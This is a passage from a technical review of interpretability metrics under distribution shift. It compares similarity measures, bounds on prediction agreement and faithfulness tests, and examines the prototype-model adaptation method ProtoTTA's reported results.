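Contribution-weighted cosine is less successful with the transformed shark model, where stripes changed from evidence for a tiger shark to evidence against one. The contributions are (6, 1) before and (8, −1) after, which gives a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.997 for the scores. The fin contribution is so large that it hides the reversal, which is obvious when the contributions are listed separately. In the four-prototype example, all the weights are the same size, so weighting leaves the cosine at 0.78.

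A model's probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to a prototype's weight for every class changes the prototype's contributions but not the probabilities. Calculating contributions from the difference between the prototype's weights for the predicted class and its closest rival avoids this problem.

### Centred cosine, ranks and top-k overlap

Subtracting an average from each vector before computing the cosine removes much of the inflation. This can be the vector's own mean, which gives the Pearson correlation, or the average vector over a dataset, as in *The False Resonance*. Subtracting the dataset average also removes the effect of prototypes that are active on nearly every image.

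Suppose three prototypes have average activations of (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) over a dataset, and two images have activations of (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). The cosine similarity between the images is 0.96 and the Pearson correlation is 0.85, both high because the first prototype's activation is always high. Subtracting the dataset average gives (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (0, −0.1, 0.1), which have a cosine similarity of −1 because the two images differ from the average in opposite directions.

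*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues for centring with an experiment on a concept bottleneck model trained on bird photographs. The experiment tested how well different similarity measures match each neuron to its correct concept, using the neuron's activations over many images. Adding 1 to every activation made the performance of cosine similarity collapse but did not change that of the other measures. The paper argues that the added constant has no functional importance because the next layer's biases can absorb it.

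That argument may not hold after adaptation, because the output layer often stays fixed. If adaptation raises the activation of a "water" prototype by 0.3 on every image and nothing compensates for it, the class scores change. Subtracting the source model's clean average from both sets of vectors would preserve this rise, but subtracting the adapted model's own average would hide it.

Centring also brings the average cosine between random pairs close to zero almost automatically. In *Ablating Archetypes*, centring reduced it to 0.002 for the language model and −0.001 for the vision model. *IsoScore* (2021) warns that such a result is not evidence that vectors are evenly spread, because random-pair cosine depends heavily on the mean of the data and can be near zero even for badly skewed data. When centred and uncentred scores support opposite conclusions, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length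 Before It Measures Homogenization* advises reporting both and finding out why.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the activations, so rescaling that preserves the order does not affect it and one extreme activation cannot dominate it. But swapping two prototypes with adjacent ranks changes the score by the same amount whether they are the two most important or two negligible ones. With hundreds of inactive prototypes, random changes among them may account for most of the score. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder, so the better measure may differ between models.

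Top-k overlap compares only the k strongest entries, which are usually the ones people see in an explanation. Its usual form is the number of entries in both top sets divided by the number in either. Two random selections of 20% of the entries share 4% of all entries on average and together cover 36%, so the chance level is about 0.11. The main disadvantage is the sharp cut-off. With k = 20, the overlap changes if the entries ranked 20th and 21st trade places, but not if the first and the 20th do. Bahumanya and colleagues combine cosine, rank correlation and top-20% overlap with three other measures in a single index for heatmaps.

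### When the coordinates don't correspond

All these measures assume that each entry means the same thing in both vectors. This is reasonable when adaptation starts from the source model and keeps its list of prototypes. The assumption fails for the hidden layers of two networks trained from different random seeds, or for two sparse dictionaries learned separately, because the same feature may be entry 7 in one and entry 4,012 in the other.

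Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing relationships between inputs. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, explain, the first step is to build, for each model, a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA then measures how well the two tables match. In the most common version, R and R′ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. The tables are S = RRᵀ and S′ = R′R′ᵀ, and

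CKA = tr(SS′) / √(tr(SS) tr(S′S′))

where tr(SS′) multiplies matching entries of the tables and adds up the products. A value of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from scale.

CKA stays the same when the coordinates are rotated or reordered, which is useful for unnamed features but a serious fault for named ones. If adaptation swapped the "fin" and "stripes" scores on every image, CKA would still be 1, although every explanation would be wrong about what the image contains. Klabunde and colleagues similarly argue that it makes no sense to treat rotated word vectors as equivalent when each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

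CKA has its own chance level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of inputs, the estimate approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever their true similarity. When a layer's activation space has many more independent directions than there are inputs, the activations for different inputs are almost perpendicular to each other. Each layer's table of similarities between inputs then has large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so the two tables match.

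The paper corrects for inflated scores by shuffling the inputs of one model many times and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the inflation depends on a layer's effective dimension, the number of directions its activations use, rather than on the width itself. Debiased CKA, a corrected version of CKA, has a chance level of zero.

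### How much agreement accuracy guarantees

Prediction stability has its own lower limit, which follows from accuracy alone. Suppose two models are right on shares a₁ and a₂ of the same inputs. They are wrong on 1 − a₁ and 1 − a₂, so the inputs that at least one of them gets wrong make up at most (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂). On all the others both are right and must agree:

agreement ≥ 1 − (1 − a₁) − (1 − a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − 1

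Two models with 80% accuracy can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of inputs. Out of 100 images, each model gets 20 wrong. If these are 40 different images, only one model is right on each of them, so the models agree only on the remaining 60. If both models make the same mistakes on the same 20 images, they agree on all 100.

The upper limit on agreement is 1 − |a₁ − a₂|, because two models with different accuracies must disagree on some inputs. Klabunde and colleagues give both limits in terms of error rates and describe a score that places the observed disagreement between them. The score is useful because agreement with a good reference tends to rise with accuracy. If the source model is 85% accurate on clean images, raising the adapted model's accuracy from 50% to 60% moves the possible range of agreement from 35–65% to 45–75%. A ten-point rise in agreement may then reflect only the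 better accuracy.

The limits can also reveal errors in published figures. Abootorabi and colleagues' text model is 91.97% accurate on clean Amazon reviews and 80.81% accurate on corrupted ones without adaptation. Its predictions on the two sets should therefore agree for at least 72.8% of reviews, but the reported stability is 50.7%, about what random pairing would produce with two equally common classes. For dog photographs, accuracy is 90.75% on clean inputs and 42.9% after adaptation with the SAR method, so agreement cannot exceed 52.2%, but the paper reports 58.0%. Either the clean and corrupted inputs were not matched correctly, or the accuracy and stability figures come from different samples or runs.

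Agreement can be high merely because one class is common. If two tissue models each label 90% of slides healthy, they agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which is far less impressive.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines a different yardstick, discrepancy, as the largest share of predictions that could change if a classifier were replaced by another of nearly the same accuracy. If ordinary retraining changes 15% of predictions, a 15% disagreement after adaptation is not unusual.

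Stability also increases when the adapted model repeats the source model's errors on clean inputs. Abootorabi and colleagues describe it as a check that adaptation does not flip predictions the source model already had right, but the formula includes every input, so correcting an error lowers the score. Restricting the calculation to inputs that the source model classified correctly would fit the stated purpose better, but it would require labels.

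### Restoring an explanation or leaving it alone

The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of similarity measure. PAC uses the clean reference, so a method scores well by undoing the effect of the shift. Bahumanya and colleagues instead compare with the source model, which favors methods that change as little as possible. Their index automatically gives a perfect score of 1.000 to an unadapted model and to methods that leave the feature-extracting layers unchanged, including T3A, which made predictions considerably worse on average. With the clean reference, the unadapted model is the baseline that other methods should beat.

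Suppose the shift has moved an explanation by a distance of 1 from A to B, and three adaptation methods have the following results.

| Method | Distance from clean explanation (A) | Distance from source model's shifted explanation (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the explanation alone | 1.0 | 0 |
| Restores most of it | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Moves it somewhere new | 0.9 | 0.8 |

When methods are compared with the clean reference, the restoring method ranks first and the inactive one last. When they are compared with the source-model reference, the inactive method ranks first and the other two are indistinguishable, even though one has nearly recovered the original explanation and the other has replaced it with something else. If adaptation moves the explanation along the straight line from B to A, getting closer to one means getting further from the other, so the two references rank methods in opposite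 orders. The only movement that both references penalize is movement away from that line.

A high score against the clean reference can still be misleading, because the original explanation may have been unfaithful or based on a shortcut.

Prediction agreement depends on the reference in the same way. Suppose the source model is right on 85% of clean images and 50% of shifted ones, and adaptation raises accuracy on the shifted images to 70%. The adapted model can then agree with the source model's predictions for the shifted images on at most 80% of them, because a 20-point gain in accuracy requires changing at least 20% of the predictions. If the reference is instead the source model's predictions for the corresponding clean images, the same gain raises the highest possible agreement from 65% to 85%.

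## How can faithfulness be tested when the inputs have shifted?

An adapted model's explanation can match the clean one exactly and still be false, so measuring their similarity doesn't test faithfulness. Researchers test it by changing the evidence identified in an explanation and checking whether the model's output changes. If a heatmap highlights a cluster of nuclei as the reason for a tumour prediction, hiding those nuclei should make the model less confident. This test requires neither labels nor clean inputs, so a hospital could run it on slides from a new scanner. But the scores also depend on how the model handles damaged inputs and how confident it is, and adaptation may change both.

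### Removing evidence or keeping only the evidence

Let ŷ be the class that the model predicts for input x, and let R be the part of x that the explanation cites. The two most common scores are

Comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R)

Sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R alone)

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "the soup was wonderful" is a positive review. Its confidence falls to 55% without "wonderful" and to 85% with only that word. If the explanation cites "wonderful", its comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.35, and its sufficiency is the second, 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it shows that the prediction depended on the word, and low sufficiency is good because it shows that the word was nearly enough by itself. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some layers removed, treats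 as a sign that the explanation may be unfaithful.

Both scores depend on how much of the input R covers, so researchers usually average over several sizes. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) for an input with N features as

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features)]

where f is the model's output and the sum runs from i = 1 to N. Removing the most important features first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the least important first gives sufficiency. The same information can be plotted. A deletion curve shows the output as features disappear, most important first, and an insertion curve shows it as they return to a blank input in the same order. A faithful ranking should make the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. Bahumanya and colleagues applied this check to pathology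 heatmaps.

Removal tests can miss evidence that the model uses. If a classifier labels an image "tumour" whenever it finds enlarged nuclei or a purple tint, hiding just one of them in an image that has both doesn't change the label. Edin and colleagues show this effect with two small four-feature models. The first needs either feature of a pair, and the second needs both. The best possible ranking scores 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the second. A low score may therefore come from redundant evidence, which is common in the data where adaptation can change which features a model uses without anyone noticing.

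### Setting a concept's value by hand

In a concept bottleneck model, a tester can change a concept score directly. The effect on class y of setting concept j to a value v is

Effect = f_y(c with c_j set to v) − f_y(c)

where c is the list of concept scores. If the output layer is linear, the effect on the logit is simply the concept's weight times the change in its score. The output has to follow, so this confirms only that the model uses the score. It does not confirm that the score measures the named concept.

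A better test makes the same change separately to the concept score and to the input, then compares the effects. In the transformed shark model described earlier, the two edits moved the logit in opposite directions, which shows that the concept scores no longer measure the concepts they are named after.

Interventions can also make a model seem to handle shift better than it does. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) corrected concept scores in ordinary concept bottleneck models and found that performance on familiar and shifted inputs converged as the number of corrections grew. Each correction replaces a score with a fixed value, so the concept vector gradually becomes one that the output layer was trained on. Good accuracy after many corrections is therefore evidence about the rule that maps concepts to classes, but not about the model's own concept scores on shifted images. Some models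 also pass information from the input to the output without going through the concepts. Corrections don't block this information, so the shift can still distort the output.

### Removal scores on text from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, just as predictions become less accurate. They fine-tuned the language model BERT separately on six sets of reviews, in two groups of three. SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews) and Yelp have positive and negative labels. Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments also have a neutral class. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested each model on its own domain and, without retraining, on the other two in its group.

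Five attribution methods ranked the words. Attention uses the weights that the network gives to words as it processes them, and scaled attention multiplies those weights by their gradients. Input-times-gradient does the same with the word vectors. The other two were Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input. The study removed or kept the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, averaged the results, and normalised them with a blank input x₀:

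Normalised comprehensiveness = [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R)] / [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x₀)]

Normalised sufficiency = [p(ŷ | R alone) − p(ŷ | x₀)] / [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x₀)]

Higher is better for both, and the study limits each to between 0 and 1. The table gives comprehensiveness for two of the methods and for a random ranking. Each cell gives the score for the model's own domain first, then the scores for the other two in the order listed.

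| Trained on | Other domains | Random | Scaled attention | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB, Yelp | 0.19 → 0.23, 0.21 | 0.39 → 0.54, 0.48 | 0.25 → 0.27, 0.24 |
| IMDB | SST, Yelp | 0.16 → 0.27, 0.21 | 0.48 → 0.46, 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.33, 0.26 |
| Yelp | SST, IMDB | 0.12 → 0.17, 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.24, 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.21, 0.23 |
| Digital music | Instruments, pantry | 0.13 → 0.19, 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.47, 0.46 | 0.10 → 0.19, 0.17 |
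| Pantry | Digital music, instruments | 0.20 → 0.19, 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.41, 0.52 | 0.15 → 0.15, 0.23 |
| Instruments | Digital music, pantry | 0.26 → 0.23, 0.27 | 0.52 → 0.46, 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.22, 0.25 |

Testing five methods on twelve changes of domain gives 60 comparisons. Comprehensiveness was higher out of domain in 41 of them, and normalised sufficiency in 21. Chrysostomou and Aletras call these increases misleading because the random ranking often improved too. Its comprehensiveness rose in ten of the twelve changes of domain, although a random ranking uses no information about the model. When the Yelp model was tested on IMDB reviews, for example, DeepLift's score rose from 0.16 to 0.23, but the random score rose from 0.12 to 0.19, so DeepLift went from 1.3 times the random score to 1.2 times. When each score is divided by the matching random score, only about 18 of the 60 comparisons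 show an increase.

One recommendation is to use an attribution method out of domain only if it beats a random ranking. When a model trained on instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, attention and DeepLift scored below random on comprehensiveness, and input-times-gradient equalled it. Scaled attention beat random in every case.

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, used the same datasets and attribution methods to test REGEX. This training procedure makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input and aligns its attention with its attributions. They report higher scores in-domain than out of domain, except for Yelp, but about half of their comprehensiveness comparisons are higher out of domain. For the REGEX model trained on SST, all five methods scored higher on IMDB and Yelp than on SST. From SST to IMDB, the score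 for scaled attention rose from 0.56 to 0.75 while the random score fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so a general sensitivity to missing words does not explain the increase. The study's figures for ordinary BERT are identical to Chrysostomou and Aletras's, so they do not count as a second measurement.

### Removal scores as data drift over time

In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) used the random baseline to study faithfulness when the test data are newer than the training data. They trained BERT on the older part of six datasets, then tested eight attribution methods on data from the same period and from two later periods. They found no consistent pattern across methods.

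Accuracy is an unreliable guide to faithfulness, most clearly on the dataset of true and false news stories. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed, from 71.1 in the training period to 70.6 and then 73.5. But the comprehensiveness of scaled attention fell from 2.85 times the random score to 0.99 and 1.06 times, so the explanations had become about as good as random choices. On news topics, by contrast, F1 fell from 89.1 to 85.5 while the comprehensiveness ratio rose from 2.95 to 3.08.

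Zhao and colleagues also question sufficiency as a measure. They trained new classifiers on only the words that an attribution method had selected. DeepLift had lower sufficiency than input-times-gradient, but classifiers trained on its words often reproduced the original model's predictions better. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a new classifier can learn to use words that the original model ignored. Its success shows that the words are informative, but not that the original model relied on them, as faithfulness requires.

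Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested whether an old explanation is true of an updated fraud detection model. The model was an isolation forest, which flags transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest. To test an explanation, he replaced its top five features with their median values from the training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score. For a model that was never updated, this change fell from 0.0349 in the first of four later periods to 0.0317 in the last, a drop of 9.1%. Detection also got worse. Some of the 9.1% drop may reflect the new transactions rather than worse explanations, since the largest change any five features could cause may have shrunk too.

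Ozechi then retrained the model on all the data up to each period. Removing the features cited by the original model's explanations changed the new model's score 72–77% as much as removing those cited by the new model's own explanations. This was still about 14 to 16 times the effect of removing random features, and the gap did not widen over time. The old explanations were therefore partly faithful to the retrained model, but less so than the new ones. The result comes from one dataset and one type of detector, but the same test can be applied to any adaptation by removing the features that the source model's explanation cites and measuring the adapted model's response.

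### Removing evidence causes a second shift

A photograph with a grey square over the nuclei, or a sentence with half its words missing, is unlike ordinary training data. The model's confidence may therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what was hidden or removed. On shifted data, the input differs from the training data in two ways, because of both the shift and the removal.

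In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that when a tester removes features from a single trained model's input and its output falls, the removal is clearly the immediate cause. They object that the size of the fall partly reflects things the model never learned from data. They imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a "mask" symbol always produces the same input, which never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on its random starting weights and other training settings. Every removal score for that model would depend on this arbitrary output.

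The choice of replacement affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways, and accuracy fell least when they used a mask symbol or hid the words from the attention layers. On short film reviews, BERT lost up to 10 points more accuracy with word vectors set to zero than with the mask symbol.

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to add a damaged copy of each example to the training data, with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This made models much more robust to missing words, by up to 22.9 points of accuracy, and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. It also lowered many faithfulness scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a linear model, fell from 52 to 36 points. Hase and colleagues argue that the lower figure is more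 meaningful, because when a model reacts erratically to missing words, it is easy to find words whose removal causes a large drop.

This remedy has limits under adaptation. It requires labelled data and has to happen during training, so it produces a different model from the one a hospital may already be using. A model that learns to cope with gaps in clean images may still not cope with gaps in blurred ones, and later adaptation could undo the benefit. Hase and colleagues also cannot guarantee that the remedy removes all influence of the random seed.

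A random baseline is a partial remedy that requires less work. If hiding any tenth of an image lowers confidence by 0.2, a fall of 0.2 after hiding the tenth that the explanation cites is no evidence for the explanation. But the random removals must resemble the removal being tested, because a heatmap usually marks one connected region, and removing scattered pixels damages an image differently from removing one large patch.

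Test-time adaptation creates a further problem because methods such as Tent recompute the normalisation statistics for every batch. A batch of masked images changes these statistics and therefore the model being tested. The tester has to freeze both the parameters and the statistics before masking any images.

### Confidence can change the score without changing the reasons

Adaptation can raise comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the cited evidence is removed, just by making the model more confident. Suppose a two-class model gives the predicted class a logit 1 higher than the other class. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If removing the cited evidence reduces this margin to 0, confidence falls to 0.50 and comprehensiveness is 0.23. If adaptation doubles every logit, the margin becomes 2 and confidence 0.88. Removing the evidence still reduces the margin to 0, so comprehensiveness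 rises to 0.38, even though every prediction is the same and every piece of evidence contributes the same share as before. Entropy minimization encourages this kind of sharpening, so a study that uses it could wrongly report that adaptation made explanations more faithful.

Removing only part of the evidence makes the effect less predictable. Suppose three features contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a margin of 1, a blank input has a margin of 0, and the explanation correctly cites the largest feature. The table shows what happens to several scores when adaptation multiplies the logits by 2 or 10.

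| Score after removing the largest feature | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Normalised by a blank input | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Divided by the average for one random feature | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.85 |
| Share of the logit margin lost | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

As the margin grows, raw comprehensiveness first rises and then collapses. It collapses because the two remaining features are enough for 98% confidence at a margin of 10. Normalising by a blank input solves the problem when removal destroys all the evidence, since the score is then 1 at any margin. Here some evidence remains, and the normalised score falls where the raw score rises. The normalised score also becomes unstable if the model is almost as confident about the blank input as about the real one. Comparing against a random baseline does not fully remove the effect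 of the margin either.

Dividing the drop in logits by the drop for a blank input removes it exactly. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses normalised logit drops, to score sparse dictionary features. Another solution is to divide the adapted model's logits by a constant that brings its average confidence back to the source model's level, and then compute the usual scores. One constant is enough if adaptation scaled all logits equally, but not if it sharpened predictions more for some images than for others. Both solutions still rely on the model's response to damaged inputs.

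### Normalised AOPC

Models can also differ in the best score that any explanation could achieve. Edin and colleagues give an example with two linear models that both output 1 for the same input. The four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The correct ranking of features has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second concentrates its evidence in fewer features. If adaptation turned the first model into the second, comprehensiveness would rise by 0.15 with no gain in faithfulness.

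Their normalised AOPC (nAOPC) places the score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could produce for that model and input:

nAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

After normalisation, both linear models score 1 for comprehensiveness. Normalisation also removes most of the confidence effect. In the three-feature example, when a ranking wrongly puts the 0.3 feature ahead of the 0.6 feature, its AOPC rises from 0.17 at margin 1 to 0.26 at margin 2, but its nAOPC rises only from 0.70 to 0.71.

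The highest possible AOPC can differ widely between real networks. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed which models appeared most faithful, but had little effect on the ranking of attribution methods within one model. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared AOPC across models, including those by Hase and colleagues, Chrysostomou and Aletras, and Li and colleagues, and suggest that these studies' findings may be misleading. This is a particular concern for REGEX, whose reported gains come from comparing two differently trained models. The same normalisation applies when comparing a source model with its adapted version, because these are also two different models.

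Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries all N! rankings, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search that keeps only the most promising ones. For a fairly small language model and a text of 512 tokens, this search took about ten minutes per example. Models trained on one news dataset needed a search 200 times as wide for stable results. Testers also have to find the limits again after each adaptation. This is impractical for a method that updates the model with every batch, unless they examine only occasional frozen copies.

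nAOPC doesn't solve the problem of damaged inputs either. It searches for the highest and lowest scores using the same masked inputs, so if the model responds to those inputs arbitrarily, the highest and lowest scores are arbitrary too.

Differences in scores that remain after normalisation may reflect real differences in faithfulness. With the best attribution method, normalised comprehensiveness on longer Yelp reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a related model, RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that attribution methods make simplifying assumptions, such as features acting independently, that fit some models better than others. If so, adaptation could make a method's explanations less faithful by moving the model further from those assumptions, even if the model's accuracy and confidence stayed the same.

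## Does adapting a prototype model restore its original reasons?

Abootorabi and colleagues designed ProtoTTA for prototype models and conclude that it restores the model's original reasoning process. The method works directly on the similarity scores from which these models compute their output. The results on bird photographs suggest that the activations partly return to those on clean images, but a general-purpose method achieved most of the same improvement. On the other three datasets, the results are mixed or conflict with the reported accuracy.

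### How ProtoTTA works

The main experiments used ProtoViT, a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and lets them exchange information). It has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species, and is 85.4% accurate on clean photographs. Each prototype consists of four sub-prototypes that can match different patches. Abootorabi and colleagues observed that corrupting an image weakens its matches with prototypes of the right species and strengthens some matches with prototypes of other species. ProtoTTA is meant to reverse this. It processes unlabelled images in batches of 128, as follows:

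1. The model compares each image with its prototypes. ProtoTTA scores each prototype by averaging its few best sub-prototype matches, so that a single freak match has less influence.
2. ProtoTTA converts each cosine similarity s to the 0-to-1 scale mentioned earlier, s̄ = (s + 1)/2.
3. It treats the model's own prediction as a provisional label, or pseudo-label, and selects the prototypes of that class.
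4. It sets aside images whose best prototype match is below a threshold, and optionally those with uncertain predictions. The remaining images form the reliable set R.
5. It takes one gradient step to lower the loss on R.

The loss is

L = (1/|R|) Σᵢ cᵢ Σₚ wₚ H(s̄ᵢₚ)

where i runs over the images in R and p over the prototypes of each image's pseudo-label. The model's confidence in its prediction is cᵢ, and wₚ is the weight of prototype p for that class in the output layer. H is the binary entropy:

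H(s̄) = −s̄ log s̄ − (1 − s̄) log(1 − s̄)

In ProtoViT, the gradient step changes only the normalisation parameters and the attention biases, which affect how much each patch draws on the others. In convolutional networks, it changes the normalisation parameters and some 1×1 convolutions, which mix feature channels at each position. The prototypes and output weights keep their source values.

### Why each prototype has its own entropy

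Tent minimizes a single entropy over all the classes, which is lowest when one class has all the probability. This suits classes because a bird belongs to only one species, but the same bird can match one prototype for its eye and another for its wing. Suppose the same kind of entropy were applied to three prototypes with converted scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the total gives shares of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.86. If the second score fell to 0.1, the entropy would fall to 0.60, so minimizing it would favor discarding a good match. (A softmax, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, gives a smaller change in the same direction.) ProtoTTA's loss doesn't favor this change because it uses the binary entropy of each score, which is 0.33 for both 0.9 and 0.1.

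Binary entropy is highest at 0.5, so minimizing it moves scores above 0.5 towards 1 and scores below 0.5 towards 0, regardless of their values on the clean image. Suppose a prototype for a red eye has a cosine similarity of 0.6 on the clean image, but noise reduces it to −0.1. Its converted score is 0.45, so the loss pushes it further down. The score can recover only if updates driven by other prototypes or images raise it, which is possible because they all share the parameters being adjusted.

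Scores can also overshoot. Suppose the clean scores are (0.9, 0.6, 0.4) and the shifted ones are (0.7, 0.55, 0.45), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.99. Fully minimizing the loss would turn the shifted scores into (1, 1, 0) and lower their cosine similarity with the clean scores to 0.92. One small step per batch won't go that far, but ProtoTTA still pushes scores away from 0.5, which restores the original matches only if the right prototypes are already on the correct side of 0.5.

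The pseudo-label creates a similar problem. If the model mistakes a cowbird for an auklet, ProtoTTA sharpens the auklet prototypes. The reliability filter removes some of these images, but it keeps any image that strongly matches a prototype, and a corrupted image can strongly match a prototype of the wrong species.

### Results on bird photographs

Abootorabi and colleagues tested ProtoViT on 13 kinds of corruption at the highest of five strengths, resetting the model before each new kind. They compared ProtoTTA with Tent and three other general methods: MEMO, which adjusts the model to make its predictions consistent across altered copies of an image; SAR, which updates the model toward parameter settings where small changes have little effect; and EATA, which updates the model only on selected images. EATA also needs about 2,000 examples from the source data, while ProtoTTA needs none.

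The table gives average accuracy and the three measures defined earlier: prototype activation consistency (PAC), the share of top evidence from the correct class's prototypes (PCA-W), and agreement with the clean predictions. All are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Accuracy | PAC | PCA-W | Prediction stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 51.9 | 88.2 | 70.8 | 54.1 |
| MEMO | 52.5 | 88.3 | 71.1 | 54.4 |
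| SAR | 52.5 | 88.9 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
| Tent | 54.0 | 88.3 | 59.1 | 46.5 |
| EATA | 58.9 | 91.3 | 81.1 | 66.5 |
| ProtoTTA | 60.1 | 91.9 | 82.6 | 68.7 |

ProtoTTA had the best result on every measure. But its PAC rose by 3.7 of the 11.8 points that separated the unadapted model from a perfect match, so even by this measure it only partly restored the original reasons. EATA, which does not use the prototypes, still achieved 85% of ProtoTTA's gain in accuracy, 84% of its gain in PAC, 87% in PCA-W and 85% in stability. ProtoTTA's proportional lead was therefore about the same on the explanation measures as on accuracy, which suggests that working on the prototypes had no special benefit for explanations.

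The stability column provides the best evidence for restoration. ProtoTTA's predictions matched the source model's predictions on the clean photographs for 68.7% of images, but only 60.1% were correct. It therefore repeated the source model's wrong answer on at least 8.6% of images. The source model was wrong on only 14.6% of clean photographs, so ProtoTTA reproduced more than half of its mistakes. The same calculation gives at least 7.6% for EATA and at least 2.2% for the unadapted model. A model could reach high accuracy without deciding as the source model did, but repeating the source model's mistakes suggests that adaptation restored some of its original way of deciding.

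Tent seems to show the opposite, since its average accuracy rose by 2.1 points while its PCA-W fell by 11.7. It may have reached correct answers while relying less on the right prototypes. PAC hardly changed, so we would have missed this shift if we had looked only at PAC. But the standard deviation of Tent's PCA-W was 32.3, compared with 11.2 for the unadapted model, which suggests that Tent did very badly on some corruptions and well on others.

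Tent's accuracy figures do not show a breakdown of that kind, since its lowest accuracy on any corruption was 39.2%. They are also hard to reconcile with its stability figures. The source model is 85.4% accurate on clean images, so stability on each corruption must be within 14.6 points of the adapted model's accuracy. Given Tent's 13 accuracies, the standard deviation of its stability can be at most about 28, but the paper reports 30.2. If this is the spread across corruptions, as it is for accuracy, the accuracy and stability figures probably come from different runs. Tent may then have lost accuracy in the run where its PCA-W fell, so the case is weak evidence that accuracy can improve while the reasons get worse. The same doubt applies to the calculation about repeated mistakes, which also combines accuracy with stability.

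### Which parts of the method matter

Abootorabi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of ProtoTTA and measured its accuracy on the bird photographs.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60.12 |
| No reliability filter | 56.33 |
| Normalisation parameters only | 59.41 |
| All learnable parameters | 51.86 |
| No confidence or prototype weights | 60.03 |
| All prototypes instead of the pseudo-label's | 60.11 |
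| Best sub-prototype match only | 60.04 |

The filter added 3.8 points, much more than the weights, the choice of prototypes or the averaging of sub-prototypes. Updating every parameter cancelled the whole gain. EATA also filters its images, which may be why its results were so close to ProtoTTA's.

The ablations report only accuracy, so they do not show which parts of the method bring activations closer to their clean values. A longer test also reports only accuracy, which showed no downward trend as ProtoTTA adapted to about 5,500 images with Gaussian noise. Prototype activations could drift during such a run without affecting accuracy.

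### A vision-language model as judge

To assess the explanations independently of these measures, Abootorabi and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a model that processes both images and text, to rate them on a subset of 100 corrupted bird photographs. For each image, it received the photograph, the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class with the matched regions highlighted, and the prototypes that contributed most, regardless of class. It scored, from 1 to 5, whether the highlighted region was a meaningful part of the bird, whether the prototypes resembled that region, and how convincing the reasoning was overall.

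| Method | Region | Prototype match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 4.14 | 3.66 | 3.53 |
| Tent | 4.03 | 3.64 | 3.59 |
| EATA | 4.18 | 3.79 | 3.75 |
| ProtoTTA | 4.30 | 3.86 | 3.78 |

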